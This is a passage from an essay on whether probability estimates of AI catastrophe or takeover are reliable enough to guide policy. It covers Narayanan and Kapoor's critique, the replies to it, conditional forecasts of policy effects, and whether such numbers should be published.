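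Those totals depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. That is still far more than anyone has for comparable disasters. The argument is about forecasters who can't tell 1% from one in a million, so it explains why no record can settle whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high. Nobody can choose between 3% and 35% either, but that is because there aren't even twenty similar events to test them against.

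Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will lean toward the high end of their range. This last point is weaker because, as a footnote in the essay explains, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range instead of the median, and the mean is the right number for the reasons Bates's readers gave. The concern about who becomes a forecaster or researcher is more serious, and it is consistent with the differences between Samotsvety's members and between the surveys.

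They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates. They want policies that would be worthwhile across many possible levels of risk and would do good even if the risk were negligible.

### Replies to the argument

Scott Alexander has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability for an event that can happen only once, a practice some people object to, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. A particular election also happens only once, but a forecaster who gives 70% to many different one-off events can check whether about 70% of them happen. People also have to act before they know how such events will turn out, and "35%" is more informative than "a serious possibility". This defence shows that Lifland's 35% is meaningful but not whether it is reliable, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's concern.

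Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends using such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues, among other things, that numbers make it possible to see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately and to hold forecasters accountable, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they favour forecasting milestones such as AI's effects on jobs. But checking predictions of AI progress does not test the probability of takeover, and the tournament's results suggest that good forecasters can do badly even on the milestones.

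A commenter on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. The commenter also asked why governments should check that a policy would be useful if the risk is negligible, but not that it would be adequate if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom bear the burden of proof for those estimates. That is a reasonable rule for a government deciding how strong the evidence must be before it acts. But the government must still judge the risk, because waiting for better evidence is a bet that waiting is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against treating 10% as a measurement, and weaker against using a range of estimates to see which policies would work across that range.

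Another commenter pointed out that even a better forecast of total risk wouldn't show a government how much a policy would change that risk. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of disaster might be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea. With AI, it is hard even to describe the equivalent of having no mission, since companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. The choice of baseline matters a lot, as Christiano and Alexander both gave much higher estimates for a world with little safety effort.

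Forecasters can at least directly answer the more useful question of how a policy would change a risk. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate American deaths from Covid-19 with no change in policy, and again assuming that the country immediately adopted a particular measure. The difference between the two answers estimates the measure's effect. The assumption of immediate adoption matters because governments tend to adopt strict measures when things are already going badly, which can make a helpful measure look harmful. An equivalent question about AI would compare the chance of takeover with and without a specific rule. The answers would be just as hard to score, but they would bear on whether to adopt the rule.

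### Publishing numbers or keeping them back

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached each number, not to stop publishing, and they praise the tournament for providing such explanations. They worry about what happens once officials repeat the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

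Published numbers can also influence later forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that future participants in reciprocal scoring might start from the tournament's medians and adjust them slightly, since everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. Estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything. jtm made a more general version of this complaint about Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, which people kept quoting without the doubts attached to it.

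The evidence so far on whether forecasters anchor on earlier estimates is mixed. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 hardly changed between the tournament and LEAP's 2026 survey, even though AI progressed much faster than they expected. Anchoring on the old figure would explain that, but the experts' median fell by more than half. The tournament's participants had also read earlier estimates before giving their own, and their answers still differed by many orders of magnitude.

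Withholding numbers can hide disagreement, because people can use the same words for very different beliefs. Two officials who both call the risk "small but real" might mean 10% and one in a million, and they would discover this only when they disagreed about a policy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side of the tournament materially. They could show this because the tournament recorded participants' numbers before and after. Without those numbers, the polite exchange of arguments might have looked like progress toward agreement.

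If people who consider the risk negligible are less willing to estimate it, published estimates will be too high on average, even if everyone who gives one is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor give no estimate of their own, but they say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which puts their limit for techno-optimism at around 0.015%. Readers can learn more about where they disagree with her from that figure than from the word "optimist".
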